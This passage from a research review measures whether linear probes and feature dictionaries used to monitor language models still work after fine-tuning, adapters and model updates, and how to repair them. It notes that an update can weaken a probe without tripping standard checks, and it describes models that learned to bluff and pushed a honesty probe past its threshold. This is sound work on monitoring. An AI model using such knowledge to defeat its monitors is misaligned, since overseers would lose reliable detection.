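The differences between Duan's four topics were as striking as those between updates. The last column of this table comes from a simple calculation, explained below, rather than a measurement.

| Probe | Median AUROC before | Median change | Big drops | AUROC below 0.70 | Predicted fall from a 40° turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.85 | −0.089 | 57% | 28% | 0.064 |
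| Harmfulness | 0.95 | −0.024 | 36% | 4% | 0.055 |
| High-stakes | 0.98 | −0.014 | 21% | 4% | 0.035 |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.99 | −0.005 | 8% | 0% | 0.023 |

These percentages understate the effect of fine-tuning because they include the quantized models, which had only 16 big drops in 840 cells. Even if all 16 were for the privacy probe, at least 82% of the privacy cells had a big drop after fine-tuning. For refusal-compliance, the figure is at most 12%.

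Part of the ordering follows from how good the probes were to begin with. Suppose that the two classes have equal, normally distributed noise in every direction, and that w originally points along the difference between their average activations. If an update turns that difference by an angle θ, the gap between the classes' average scores shrinks by a factor of cos θ. The AUROC becomes

AUROC′ = Φ(cos θ × Φ⁻¹(AUROC))

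where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. A turn of 40 degrees then costs the privacy probe almost three times as much as the refusal-compliance probe, because classes that start far apart can move closer together before they overlap much. This model puts the four probes in the right order. It does not explain the size of the differences, though, since the actual median losses differ by a factor of 17. The updates must have disturbed the privacy probe's direction more than the others.

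Duan offers two possible reasons. First, the privacy probe is meant to detect a narrow detail, whether otherwise similar texts contain specific personal information. The model may represent such details along weak directions that training can easily displace. Second, two of the seven fine-tuning conditions, the privacy adapter and its merged version, directly retrain how the model handles personal information.

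The second reason can't be the whole explanation. In a smaller set of three updates, which included safety training as well as privacy training, the privacy probe lost 0.13 to 0.15 of its AUROC under all three. The harmfulness probe fits the idea better, since it lost only 0.017 under privacy training and more under safety training. But the refusal-compliance probe, whose subject is close to what the safety adapter learned, hardly changed. A developer therefore can't tell which probes will still work just by checking whether an adapter's training data covers the same topic.

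AUROC also understates some losses that matter in practice. The high-stakes probe's median AUROC fell by only 0.014, but the share of positives it caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by a median of 12 percentage points. The 12-point figure is noisy because a balanced test set of 300 texts contains about 150 negatives, so a 1% rate allows only one false alarm. Still, the other three probes also caught fewer positives at this rate.

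The tests may even underestimate how much performance monitors lose when they read the model's answers rather than its prompts. In a check on 12 cells, AUROC fell by 0.082 for probes on the response and by 0.030 for probes on the prompt.

### The information moves but usually survives

A frozen probe can fail for two reasons. Training may have erased the information, so that the updated model's activations no longer distinguish, say, texts with personal information from texts without it, and no probe could recover the distinction from them. Or the model may still represent the distinction, but along a different direction that the old w does not measure, in which case the monitor needs a new direction.

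Duan tested this by training new probes on the updated models' activations in 42 cells, using the same labels and layer as before. The new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so the updated models must still have contained nearly all the information needed to separate the classes.

This result alone does not show that the original feature moved, because a newly trained probe might have found another cue that correlates with the labels. A better test would keep the old probe and look for a simple transformation of the activations that makes it work again.

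There is some independent evidence for such transformations. A research abstract published by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes probes whose direction is a weighted sum of as few as 10 activations. Affine transformations of the representation, such as rotations, stretches and shifts, do not affect these probes. The researchers conclude that simple transformations partly explain some cases of poor probe transfer from a base model to a fine-tuned one, and that the structure of the representation changes less than other methods suggest.

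### Repairing a probe without labels

Duan's repair method, label-free realignment, looks for a transformation of this kind. It starts with a set of prompts that need no labels and do not appear in the probe's test data. The developer runs each prompt through both the old model and the updated one and saves the two activations, h and h′, from the layer the probe reads. The next step is to fit a matrix A that turns the new activations back into the old ones as closely as possible:

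Ah′ ≈ h

From then on, the developer multiplies each new activation by A before passing it to the frozen probe. The score is

s = w·(Ah′) + b = (Aᵀw)·h′ + b

The right-hand side shows that realignment is equivalent to giving the probe a new weight vector, Aᵀw. Refitting also gives the probe a new weight vector, but it needs labelled examples to find one, whereas realignment uses the way ordinary activations moved. Aᵀw can be computed once and stored, so the repaired probe takes no more compute to run than the old one.

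Duan tested 216 cells. Of these, 105 needed no repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. Duan had also prepared more demanding repairs, ending with a full refit, but no cell needed them.

The rule for success was lenient, because a repair counted if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought the AUROC above 0.70. As written, the second condition would accept a harmfulness probe that started at 0.95 and was repaired only to 0.75. The scores are more convincing. Across the three updates tested, the best realigned privacy probes averaged between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 on the original model, and the harmfulness probes reached 0.954 to 0.958, compared with 0.951. These are the best results among the label-free options, so they may slightly overstate the method's performance.

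Two controls suggest that the method works because it matches each prompt's old and new activations. In one, Duan replaced A with a random rotation. In the other, Duan fitted A to shuffled pairs, matching the old activation of one prompt with the new activation of another. Both made the probes much worse. The successful repairs therefore support the view that the update moved the information, because the old w works again once the activations have been moved back.

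Unmerged adapters make realignment easier, although the proposal relies on a different advantage. Realignment requires activations from the old model, which anyone with an unmerged adapter can get by switching the adapter off. After full fine-tuning, it requires a saved copy of the old weights or activations. Someone who receives only merged weights cannot use the method.

The repair restores ranking but not necessarily the alarm threshold. It also cannot extend a probe's coverage. The matrix A is fitted to reproduce the old model's activations, so if an update adds something the old model never represented, A has nothing to map it to.

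### Predicting which probes will fail

Testing every probe after every update takes time, so Duan also asked whether developers could predict which probes to check first. Duan trained standard machine learning models to predict each probe's change in AUROC from information available before the test, including the topic, the layer, the type of update, the probe's original performance, and geometric measurements such as the distance between the average activations of the two classes.

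A fair test needs a strong baseline, because someone who knows only that privacy probes are fragile and quantization is harmless can already predict the changes fairly well. Duan compared the predictors with eight lookup tables, which predict the average change in similar cells. The score was Spearman correlation, which measures how well the predicted order matches the real one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

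| Left out of the training data | Best lookup table | Best predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| One type of update | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| One probe topic | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| One model | 0.64 | 0.67 |

The predictors did better every time, but for a new model the improvement was less than the 0.05 that Duan had set as a meaningful margin. The study had only two models, so Duan had to train the predictor on one and test it on the other. The results for new updates may also be too favourable, because merged and unmerged adapters are nearly the same. When Duan held out one of them, the predictor was still trained on the other.

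Even so, the ranking could save work. When only 30% of the probes could be rechecked, choosing them with the predictor caught up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than choosing them with the alternatives. Duan recommends using the predictor to decide what to test first, not as a substitute for testing.

None of the listed features measures the adapter's own weights. An auditor who has the adapter could calculate its spectral norm in each layer, or the angle between its output directions and w, before running any prompts. If confining an update to an adapter makes the update easier to inspect, these numbers should improve the predictions, but Duan did not test them.

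### Building probes that drift less

Bakker and Louizos tried to make the probe more robust before an update, whereas realignment repairs it afterward. They mainly wanted to move probes between entirely different models, whose activations share no axes and may differ in length. To do this, they describe each text by its relation to a fixed set of reference texts, called anchors, instead of using its raw activation.

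In the update experiment, the anchors were the 315 prompts in the probe's training set. Bakker and Louizos saved the original model's activation for each anchor. For any other text, they measured the angle between its activation and each saved anchor activation, which gave a list of 315 angles:

R(x) = [angle(g(x), g(a₁)), …, angle(g(x), g(a₃₁₅))]

They then trained an ordinary linear probe on this list. In the local version, g(x) is the activation at one layer, and in the global version it is the joined activations of all six layers. After the update, the probe and the saved anchor activations stay the same, and only g(x) comes from the new model.

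| Model and update | Training examples | Ordinary probe | Local anchored | Global anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, LoRA | 256 | −9.7 | −6.8 | −3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, LoRA | 512 | −8.0 | −4.0 | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, QLoRA | 256 | −9.3 | −7.4 | −4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, QLoRA | 512 | −9.8 | −7.1 | −3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 256 | −8.1 | −13.0 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 512 | −5.1 | −6.5 | −0.4 |
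| Qwen2.5-7B, QLoRA | 256 | −4.8 | −6.7 | −0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, QLoRA | 512 | −5.8 | −7.5 | −1.2 |

The numbers are average changes in AUROC, in points. Global anchored probes lost much less AUROC than ordinary ones in every case, and almost none on the 7B model. They also started with an AUROC of over 0.99, so this robustness did not require a weaker probe.

It is less clear that the anchors produced the benefit. On the 7B model, local anchored probes did worse than ordinary probes, by as much as 5 points. The global version differs from the ordinary probe by both using anchors and combining six layers. The update experiment did not include an ordinary probe trained on the same six layers together, so combining layers may account for much of the benefit. Using the cosine of each angle instead of the angle itself raised the global probes' losses on the 3B model to between 6 and 8 points.

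Bakker and Louizos recomputed the anchors' activations with the updated model and found no consistent benefit for the global probes, which sometimes did worse. This is evidence against one natural explanation for the method's success, that an update moves the anchors and other texts in the same way and so roughly preserves the angles between them. If that were so, recomputing should have helped. Keeping the old anchor activations is also convenient, because the developer no longer needs the old model.

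Quantization also lowered probe scores in these tests. Ordinary probes on the 3B model lost 3.6 points with 4-bit weights and 2.3 points with 8-bit weights, mostly because of a single layer. Those on the 7B model lost less than half a point.

### Would a lower rank help?

Duan and Bakker and Louizos used rank 16 for every adapter, so their results do not show whether a smaller rank would keep more probes working. The closest evidence comes from *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, which trained four adapters on the attention layers of Gemma-2-9B, with ranks of 4, 8, 16 and 32. All four used the same 10,000 training examples, number of passes through the data, learning rate and scaling factor α/r.

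| Layer | Rank 4 | Rank 8 | Rank 16 | Rank 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18 | 20 | 19 | 22 |
| 18 | 61 | 67 | 66 | 74 |
| 38 | 321 | 345 | 321 | 331 |

The table gives the average length of the activation drift. Cutting the rank from 32 to 4 reduced the drift by 19% at layer 5 but by only 3% at layer 38, where rank 8 produced the most drift. The lower-rank adapters also fitted their training data less well. Depth had a much larger effect than rank. The drift grew about eighteenfold between layers 5 and 38, although activations usually grow with depth too.

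This suggests that lowering the rank would do little to protect probes, particularly in later layers. But the study used one model and one random seed, and it measured the length of the drift without testing a frozen probe. A low-rank adapter could produce drift of the same length at a different angle to w. Nobody appears to have published a direct test that freezes a set of probes and varies only the rank.

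### The missing comparison with full fine-tuning

The argument for confining training to adapters is that existing inspection tools should remain more reliable after adapter training than after unrestricted training. Neither Duan nor Bakker and Louizos fully fine-tuned a model on the same data, so their experiments cannot test this claim. They do show that using an adapter is not enough on its own to keep a probe reliable. Full fine-tuning might be much worse, but it might also be no worse, or even better, if spreading the change over more directions makes it less likely to interfere with any one probe.

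LoRA and full fine-tuning may have similar effects on activations. Most of the models studied in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, a LessWrong post, were LoRA fine-tunes, according to a comment by one of the researchers. When the researchers added the difference between old and new activations to the base model, it wrote about the subject of the fine-tuning. They later found the same effect in fully fine-tuned models. This shows that full fine-tuning also leaves a recognisable shift in the activations, but it doesn't show which method harms a probe more.

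A fair comparison would have to match the models on both training data and performance on the new task. At the same learning rate, the two methods can learn different amounts, and a model that has learned less will probably have drifted less.

The probes in these experiments may also be unusually fragile. Bakker and Louizos trained theirs on 315 examples, while an activation in Qwen2.5-3B has 2,048 dimensions. With so few examples, many weight vectors separate the training data perfectly, and some rely on directions that have little to do with the topic. If activations drifted along one of those directions, the scores would change even if the model's representation of harmful requests stayed the same. Duan's probes had fewer than 600 training examples each. A production probe trained on far more data, or one in a much larger model, might be more robust, but the largest model in either team's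 update experiments had about 7 billion parameters.

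## Released model updates and the drift of alarm thresholds

If a low rank protects probes, then updates with no limit on rank should do more damage. Ordinary model releases can test this, because their developers did not confine the changes to small adapters. Two studies from late 2026 froze probes fitted to one public model and applied them to its successors. The probes ranked cases almost as well as before, and their performance declined less than that of the probes in Duan's adapter experiments. But many of the old alarm thresholds stopped working, as also happened with some adapters.

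### Probes on distilled and chat models

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models, which have only been pre-trained, and applied each probe unchanged to two successors of the same base. One was the developer's own chat model, and the other was a distilled reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base on about 800,000 examples prepared with its stronger R1 model. By comparison, Bakker and Louizos trained their adapters on at most 512 examples.

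The prompts came from XSTest, which Duan also used for the refusal-compliance probe. It contains 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones that use the same alarming words. For example, it includes a question about killing a Python process and one about killing a person. Tsatsos tested each probe on prompt types absent from its training data.

Tsatsos also measured how far each update rotated the safety direction, which points from the average activation on safe prompts to the average activation on unsafe ones.

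| Base model | AUROC on base | On distilled model | On chat model | Turn, distilled | Turn, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.872 | 35° | 34° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.925 | 35° | 24° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.926 | 31° | 17° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.938 | 31° | 17° |

The direction turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench, AUROC changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

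These results don't rule out a loss. The XSTest figures are averages over eight overlapping splits of 450 prompts. For the distilled 7B model, the confidence interval includes a loss of 0.045, and the interval is too narrow because the splits overlap. The agreement across four models and two sets of prompts is better evidence than any single row.

### How a probe survives a 35-degree turn

In the simple model used earlier for Duan's probes, a turn by an angle θ leaves a fraction cos θ of the separation between the two classes. The cosine falls slowly at first, so a turn of 35 degrees still leaves 82%. A new probe trained on the distilled Llama model reached an AUROC of 0.930. The formula predicts 0.886 for the old probe, which scored 0.897.

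That prediction compares the old probe with a new one on the same updated model. An operator would usually compare the old probe with its own earlier performance, which a turn in the safety direction may not reduce. Suppose the difference between the class averages is (1, 0) in the base model, and the probe's weight vector w points the same way. An update then changes the difference to (1, 0.6). The safety direction has turned by 31 degrees, but the gap along w is still 1. If the scores are no more spread out than before, the old probe separates the classes as well as it did before the update. A new probe could do better by also using the second component.

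The measurements are consistent with this explanation. In all eight cases, probes trained on the successors scored higher than the original probes had on the base models, so the updates had made the classes slightly easier to separate.

The old probes also kept more of the available separation on the distilled models than the angle predicts, 88 to 98% instead of 82 to 86%. Tsatsos suggests that part of the turn was in directions the probe does not read. On the chat models, the probes kept more than predicted in some cases and less in others, so the pattern is tentative.

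Distillation turned the safety direction by about as much as it turned 38 control directions, which Tsatsos built from unrelated labels such as whether a prompt begins with "How". The angle of the turn did not predict the change in AUROC, so an auditor can't measure the angle instead of testing the probe.

Full updates rotated many directions at once in these models, and the probes still ranked prompts about as well as before. This weakens one argument for adapters, that an update confined to a few directions cannot rotate the whole residual stream. Limiting rotation may protect against something that does little harm in practice.

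### False alarms on prompts that only sound harmful

A probe can transfer well and still be a poor detector. Tsatsos tested the probes at their default threshold, a score of zero, on OR-Bench prompts and ordinary instructions. On the base models, the probes flagged 59 to 81% of toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions, but they also flagged 29 to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful.

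The probes therefore partly detect alarming language. They beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC on XSTest, where both classes contain such language, and by 0.03 to 0.20 on OR-Bench.

On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38 to 68% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful. Their AUROC on the OR-Bench prompts changed by at most 0.042, which suggests that many scores rose together. However, Tsatsos had not set the threshold for a particular false-positive rate, so these figures don't show how an alarm with a carefully chosen threshold would have behaved.

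### Thresholds after 16 public updates

To test this, Shire and Kim trained each probe on 3,200 prompts and chose the best layer using only the old model. They set the threshold so that 1% of benign prompts triggered the alarm, then applied both the probe and the threshold unchanged to the new model. A 1% threshold depends on a handful of the highest benign scores, so they repeated the calculation with 1,000 random splits of the benign prompts and averaged the results.

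The updates included base models turned into chat models, new versions of existing models, and single stages of post-training. Two of the 16 updates were tested on two datasets each, giving 18 tests. Shire and Kim say a threshold fails closed if the false-positive rate at least doubles, and fails open if the rate falls by at least half.

Ten thresholds failed closed, one failed open and seven did neither. No AUROC changed by more than 0.0058, and none of the 18 probes met Duan's criteria for being stale. This table shows seven of the tests:

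| Update | False-positive rate, new ÷ old | Harmful prompts caught, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 → Instruct v0.1 | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B → chat model | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B → Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B → chat model | 1.6 | 37% → 43% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| OLMo-2-7B → supervised fine-tuning | 5.9 | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
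| OLMo-2-7B, next stage (preference training) | 1.05 | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 → v0.2 | 0.055 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, almost the same increase as in the earlier made-up example, where every score rose by the same amount. The ratio in the table is higher because it averages the ratios from all the random divisions.

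The failure in the last row is more dangerous. The share of harmful prompts caught fell from 0.738 to 0.365. False alarms also became less frequent, so operators would have had less reason to suspect a problem. An operator who checked only AUROC would have approved both Mistral updates. But only one of the 18 thresholds failed in this direction, so it is unclear how common such failures are.

Other general checks did little better. Shire and Kim compared the activations of Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B using a standard similarity measure with a maximum of 1. The score was at least 0.993 at every layer, yet the false-positive rate had tripled. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network did not solve the problem either. The network's threshold failed in seven of nine tests, compared with eight for the linear probe.

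A looser threshold was less sensitive. With a target of 5% false positives, five of the 18 thresholds failed closed and one failed open. Several of the others had only just crossed the cutoff at the 1% target, so the drift had not necessarily disappeared.

### Which kinds of training move a threshold

False alarms increased most when base models were trained to follow instructions. Later training stages had much smaller effects. After OLMo-2's supervised fine-tuning, neither preference training nor the final stage changed its false-positive rate by more than 6%. Two later stages of Tulu-3 lowered that model's rate by 22% and about 10%.

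Shire and Kim also summarise two anonymous submissions from October 2026 with similar findings. *The Base Case* studied OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B with a 5% false-positive target, and it too found that rankings held while thresholds drifted. Updates of an already post-trained model moved a threshold less than updates of a base model. *Fighting the Drift* compared frozen probes with refitted ones on OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B and found that most of the gap between them appeared after supervised fine-tuning.

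The input format may explain some of this. Shire and Kim gave the OLMo-2 base model plain text but put the fine-tuned model's prompts in a chat template, the fixed layout that marks where a user's message begins and ends. In most of the other tests that began with a base model, both models received plain text, which is not the usual input for chat models. These choices prevent a clean comparison between the stages of training.

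Reinforcement learning gave mixed results. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos examined models that had received only reinforcement learning after pre-training. Their activations on each prompt had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with those of the base model, so the run barely tested whether probes still work after a model changes.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) shows that reinforcement learning can still make a probe's threshold unreliable when it changes the behaviour the probe is meant to track. The study's probe distinguishes questions a model can answer by derivation from questions with no derivable answer, and a positive score means derivable. In ten runs where the model learned to bluff, the average score ended between +2 and +13 on underivable questions and between +22 and +27 on derivable ones. The probe still separated the two groups well, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99, but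 both averages were now above the original cutoff, so the threshold failed in the runs where a monitor would have been most useful. In the runs where the model stayed honest, underivable questions kept clearly negative average scores.

### The two-moment model

Shire and Kim found that two numbers explain most of the change in false alarms: the mean and the standard deviation of the scores on benign prompts. Their two-moment model takes each old score x and rescales it so that the whole set has the new mean and standard deviation:

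x̃ = μ₁ + (x − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

Here μ₀ and σ₀ are the old mean and standard deviation, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the new ones. The share of rescaled scores at or above the old threshold is the model's estimate of the new false-positive rate.

The spread matters because an alarm threshold is far in the tail of the benign scores. Suppose again that benign scores start with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the threshold of 2.33 gives 1% false alarms. Raising the mean to 0.5 increases the rate to 3.4%. Raising the standard deviation to 1.3 instead increases it to 3.7%. Both changes together increase it to 8%.

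Shire and Kim fixed the criteria for success for the nine updates in the second part of their study before they had any evaluation scores. Across 63 measurements at various layers, the model's estimate was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change 90.5% of the time, compared with 73% for a version that used only the mean. Many of these thresholds had barely moved, which makes the task easier. Among the 22 that had moved more, the full model was within that factor 77% of the time and the mean-only version 41%.

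The drift model can explain drift only after an update, because it requires scores from the updated model. It is also the basis for a simple check. An operator can run stored benign prompts through the updated model, calculate the mean and standard deviation of their scores, and estimate the new false-positive rate from a normal curve. Across 156 measurements at different layers, this check flagged 92% of the thresholds that had failed and passed 90% of those that had not. A check based on Duan's AUROC criteria flagged 2% of the failures.

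Simply counting the stored prompts that crossed the threshold worked about equally well, catching 94% of failures and clearing 89% of the others. An operator who has kept enough benign prompts hardly needs the model to detect a problem.

### Re-setting the threshold

The operator can reset the alarm threshold using the same stored prompts, by scoring them on the updated model and picking the threshold that 1% of them now reach. This requires no new labels and no change to the probe. With 1,000 stored prompts, it brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine tests where Shire and Kim tried it.

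Resetting the threshold restores the false-positive rate, but detection may still be worse than before the update. After the update from Mistral-7B to its chat version, the old threshold caught 79% of harmful prompts, with 15% false alarms. The new threshold caught 35%, compared with 40% before the update. Most of the apparent improvement under the old threshold came from flagging more prompts of all kinds, harmful or not.

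The result also depends on which prompts the operator stored. *The Base Case* found that resetting the threshold worked only when the stored benign prompts came from the same population as those used to validate the original threshold. A few harmful prompts stored by mistake can raise the threshold far too high, because a 1% threshold on 1,000 prompts sits near the tenth-highest score. Ten harmful prompts with very high scores would push it above every benign score. In Shire and Kim's tests, the probe then caught less than 2% of harmful prompts. They also found that someone who controls an update can sometimes weaken a probe without triggering either the AUROC check or the false-positive check.

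Live traffic is a risky substitute for stored prompts. One method keeps the threshold at the same percentile of recent unlabelled scores, which assumes the share of harmful requests stays constant. When that share rose from 1% to 5%, the detection rate fell to between 20% and 32%.

Duan's label-free realignment, which maps new activations back to old ones, does not replace re-setting the alarm threshold. Shire and Kim fitted the map by regression and ran 27 tests, nine of them on adapters. In every test, the false-positive rate after realignment was still more than a factor of 1.5 away from its target. With a map restricted to rotations and reflections, the rate was that far off in 13 of the 27 tests. An operator who realigns a probe should therefore also measure its false-positive rate.

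Re-setting the threshold also calls for caution, because it does not restore accuracy for every probe. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) used rank-16 adapters to study how fine-tuning on harmful examples removes refusals. Across 72 tests on six models, frozen probes for harmful prompts kept AUROCs of 0.750 to 0.995, but accuracy at the old threshold was 0.60 or lower in 49 tests. Re-setting the threshold on benign prompts gave accuracies from 0.45 to 0.97. Two-thirds of the evaluation prompts were harmful, so flagging every prompt would have given an accuracy of 0.67.

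### Rank-16 adapters on Mistral-7B

Shire and Kim also trained their own adapters, so adapters and released updates can be compared using the same probes. They trained rank-16 adapters on the attention and MLP layers of Mistral-7B v0.1 and measured the results after 25, 100 and 400 steps. Of the three datasets they used, Alpaca contains general instructions, and HH-harmless and PKU-SafeRLHF are about safety.

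| Training data | Steps | False-positive rate at worst layer, as multiple of target (95% range) | Change in share of harmful prompts caught, layer 12 | Length of shift, layer 12 | Cosine with probe, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 25 | 0.7–2.6 | +0.04 | 28.9 | −0.001 |
| Alpaca | 100 | 0.6–2.4 | +0.03 | 17.5 | −0.001 |
| Alpaca | 400 | 0.7–2.6 | +0.03 | 16.1 | −0.003 |
| HH-harmless | 25 | 29.4–39.4 | +0.38 | 59.0 | 0.059 |
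| HH-harmless | 100 | 8.9–15.2 | +0.22 | 27.2 | 0.049 |
| HH-harmless | 400 | 9.8–14.7 | +0.21 | 23.3 | 0.057 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 25 | 16.7–26.0 | +0.27 | 51.2 | 0.041 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 100 | 8.4–12.7 | +0.11 | 22.3 | 0.035 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 400 | 9.8–14.9 | +0.19 | 25.1 | 0.046 |

With Alpaca, the average false-positive rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target after 25 steps and 1.4 times after 100. With the safety datasets, it was between 10 and 34 times the target. All nine adapters had the same rank, so rank cannot explain the difference.

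On every dataset, threshold errors were largest after only 25 training steps, when the average shift in activations was also at or near its largest. An operator therefore can't assume that a short training run is harmless.

The shifts were nearly at right angles to the probe, with even the largest cosine, 0.059, giving an angle of almost 87 degrees. But that cosine is nearly five times the average for a random direction, and the shift was long. Measured in standard deviations of the individual activation features, the part along the probe's direction is about 3.5 for HH-harmless after 25 steps and −0.04 for Alpaca. Shire and Kim suggest that safety training moves benign prompts towards the side the probe treats as harmful, though they did not test this as a cause.

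The HH-harmless training conversations contained some of the prompts used to evaluate the probe, from 55 different prompts at 25 steps to 763 at 400 steps. At 400 steps, the overlap covered about 8% of the benign Aegis prompts and 6% of the harmful ones. The result held when Shire and Kim removed the matching prompts from the evaluation. PKU-SafeRLHF had no exact overlap, so it provides the cleaner contrast with Alpaca. Each dataset had only one training run, so the ranges in the table do not include variation between runs.

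### Comparing adapters with full updates

Judged by AUROC, full updates look safer than adapters:

| Test | Kind of update | Input format | Where the probe reads | Training prompts per probe | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsatsos | Full, from base models | Plain text | Last 8 tokens, best layer | 375–400 | −0.011 to +0.027 |
| Shire and Kim, releases | Full, from base and chat models | Plain text or chat | Average over tokens, best layer | 3,200 | At most 0.006 either way |
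| Shire and Kim, adapters | Rank 16, from a base model | Plain text | Average over tokens, best layer | 3,200 | Median −0.009 |
| Duan, LoRA | Rank 16, from chat models | Chat | Last token, six fixed layers | Under 600 | Median −0.037 |

The rows differ in far more than rank, and some of the other differences, such as the token position used for the reading, probably matter a lot. At the last token of a chat prompt, a model is about to begin its reply, so training that changes its replies may have a particularly strong effect there. When Shire and Kim read the last position instead of averaging over tokens, the AUROC change for OLMo-2's supervised fine-tuning went from +0.003 to −0.048. That loss, from a full update, is larger than Duan's median for adapters. Shire and Kim also reselected the layer and probe settings for the last-position test, so position may not account for all of the change.

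The choice of layer also matters. In Shire and Kim's study, full updates lowered AUROC by as much as 0.106 at layers other than the best one. Duan averages over six fixed layers, some of which an operator might not have chosen.

The studies also cover different topics. Duan's largest losses came from a privacy probe, while Tsatsos, like Shire and Kim, studied only harmful requests. On XSTest, the median loss for Duan's probes was only 0.005, close to what Tsatsos found, although that median includes quantized models as well as adapters. Bakker and Louizos, however, found losses of 5 to 10 points on XSTest after small adapter updates, so it remains unclear whether topic explains the different results.

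The small number of training prompts is a less convincing explanation. Tsatsos trained each probe on activations with thousands of dimensions from at most 450 prompts, and the probes still transferred well.

Mistral-7B v0.1 allows the closest comparison between adapters and released full updates, because Shire and Kim used the same base model, prompts, layer and input format for both. The full update to Instruct v0.1 multiplied the false-positive rate by 17, while the update to the v0.2 base model left it almost unchanged, at 1.01 times its old value. The adapters' effects varied similarly widely, depending on their training data.

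The best evidence for low rank is that the Alpaca adapters disturbed the probe far less than Instruct v0.1 did, although both taught the model to follow instructions. But Alpaca training used only 6,400 examples, and the adapters may have disturbed the probe less because they changed the model less. With different training data, a low-rank adapter still did serious damage. After 25 steps on HH-harmless, it had raised the share of harmful prompts caught at the old threshold by 0.375, almost as much as the 0.395 from the full update to Instruct v0.1.

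## Whether a feature dictionary still describes the model after the update

A feature dictionary is harder to check than a probe. A probe produces one score for each input, and an operator with labelled cases can check whether that score still works. A dictionary produces thousands of feature activations at once, and most features have no test set. Researchers therefore usually start by measuring how accurately the old dictionary reconstructs the updated model's activations. Old dictionaries often pass this test, even after full fine-tuning, but a dictionary can pass while many of its feature labels are no longer accurate.

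### Reconstruction after full fine-tuning

Early results were encouraging. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained one dictionary on a middle layer of Mistral-7B and another on the same layer of its chat version. They then ran the chat model with each dictionary's reconstruction in place of the real activation. The chat model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, was 1.70 with its real activations and 10.37 with zeros in their place. Both dictionaries recovered about 99% of that difference, with the base model's dictionary only slightly behind.

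The figure overstates how well both dictionaries work. Recovering 99% still adds about 0.09 to the loss, and the researchers call the comparison with zeros very unrealistic. They also excluded the fewer than 1% of tokens with unusually long activations, such as the marker that begins a text, because the old dictionary could not reconstruct them. Transfer failed altogether on Gemma v1 2B, probably because the chat version's weights were unusually far from the base model's.

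The team repaired the old Mistral dictionary by training it further on 5 million tokens of chat-model activations, compared with 800 million for a new dictionary. The repaired dictionary performed about as well as the new one, including on long activations.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* tested two models that had received full fine-tuning for a particular skill, and found one clear success and one clear failure:

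| | Mistral-7B, mathematics | Gemma v1 2B, Python code |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine between old and new activations | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Variance explained, before → after | 0.68 → 0.58 | 0.97 → −10.27 |
| Loss added by the reconstruction, before → after | 0.15 → 0.16 | 0.51 → 4.21 |
| Average correlation between a feature's readings on the two models | 0.96 | 0.39 |

A variance explained of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that the dictionary does no better than always returning the average activation. The Gemma result is far below zero, so the old dictionary did much worse than that. This Gemma model had gone through two updates, because its developer started from the chat version. The test texts resembled the dictionaries' training data, so even the Mistral dictionary might have done worse on mathematics or code, where the updates presumably changed the models most.

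*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test on six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths in each. Each dictionary had 65,536 features, with 100 active for any one activation. Moving from web text to chat conversations, still on the base model, raised the unexplained variance by about 5%. Moving from the base model to the chat model added another 2 to 3%, so most of the loss in quality came from the change of text rather than from the update. The base model's dictionary was about 9% worse than one trained on the chat model itself.

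### Different features for the same text

Galichin and colleagues also compared which features were active in the base and chat models. They used only tokens on which the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which made up 13 to 17% of all tokens depending on the layer. For each token, they divided the number of features active in both models by the number active in either. The ratio ranged from 0.1 to 0.5, so with 100 active features per token, the models shared only about 18 to 67. The overlap is presumably higher on other tokens, since these were selected because the two models disagreed on them.

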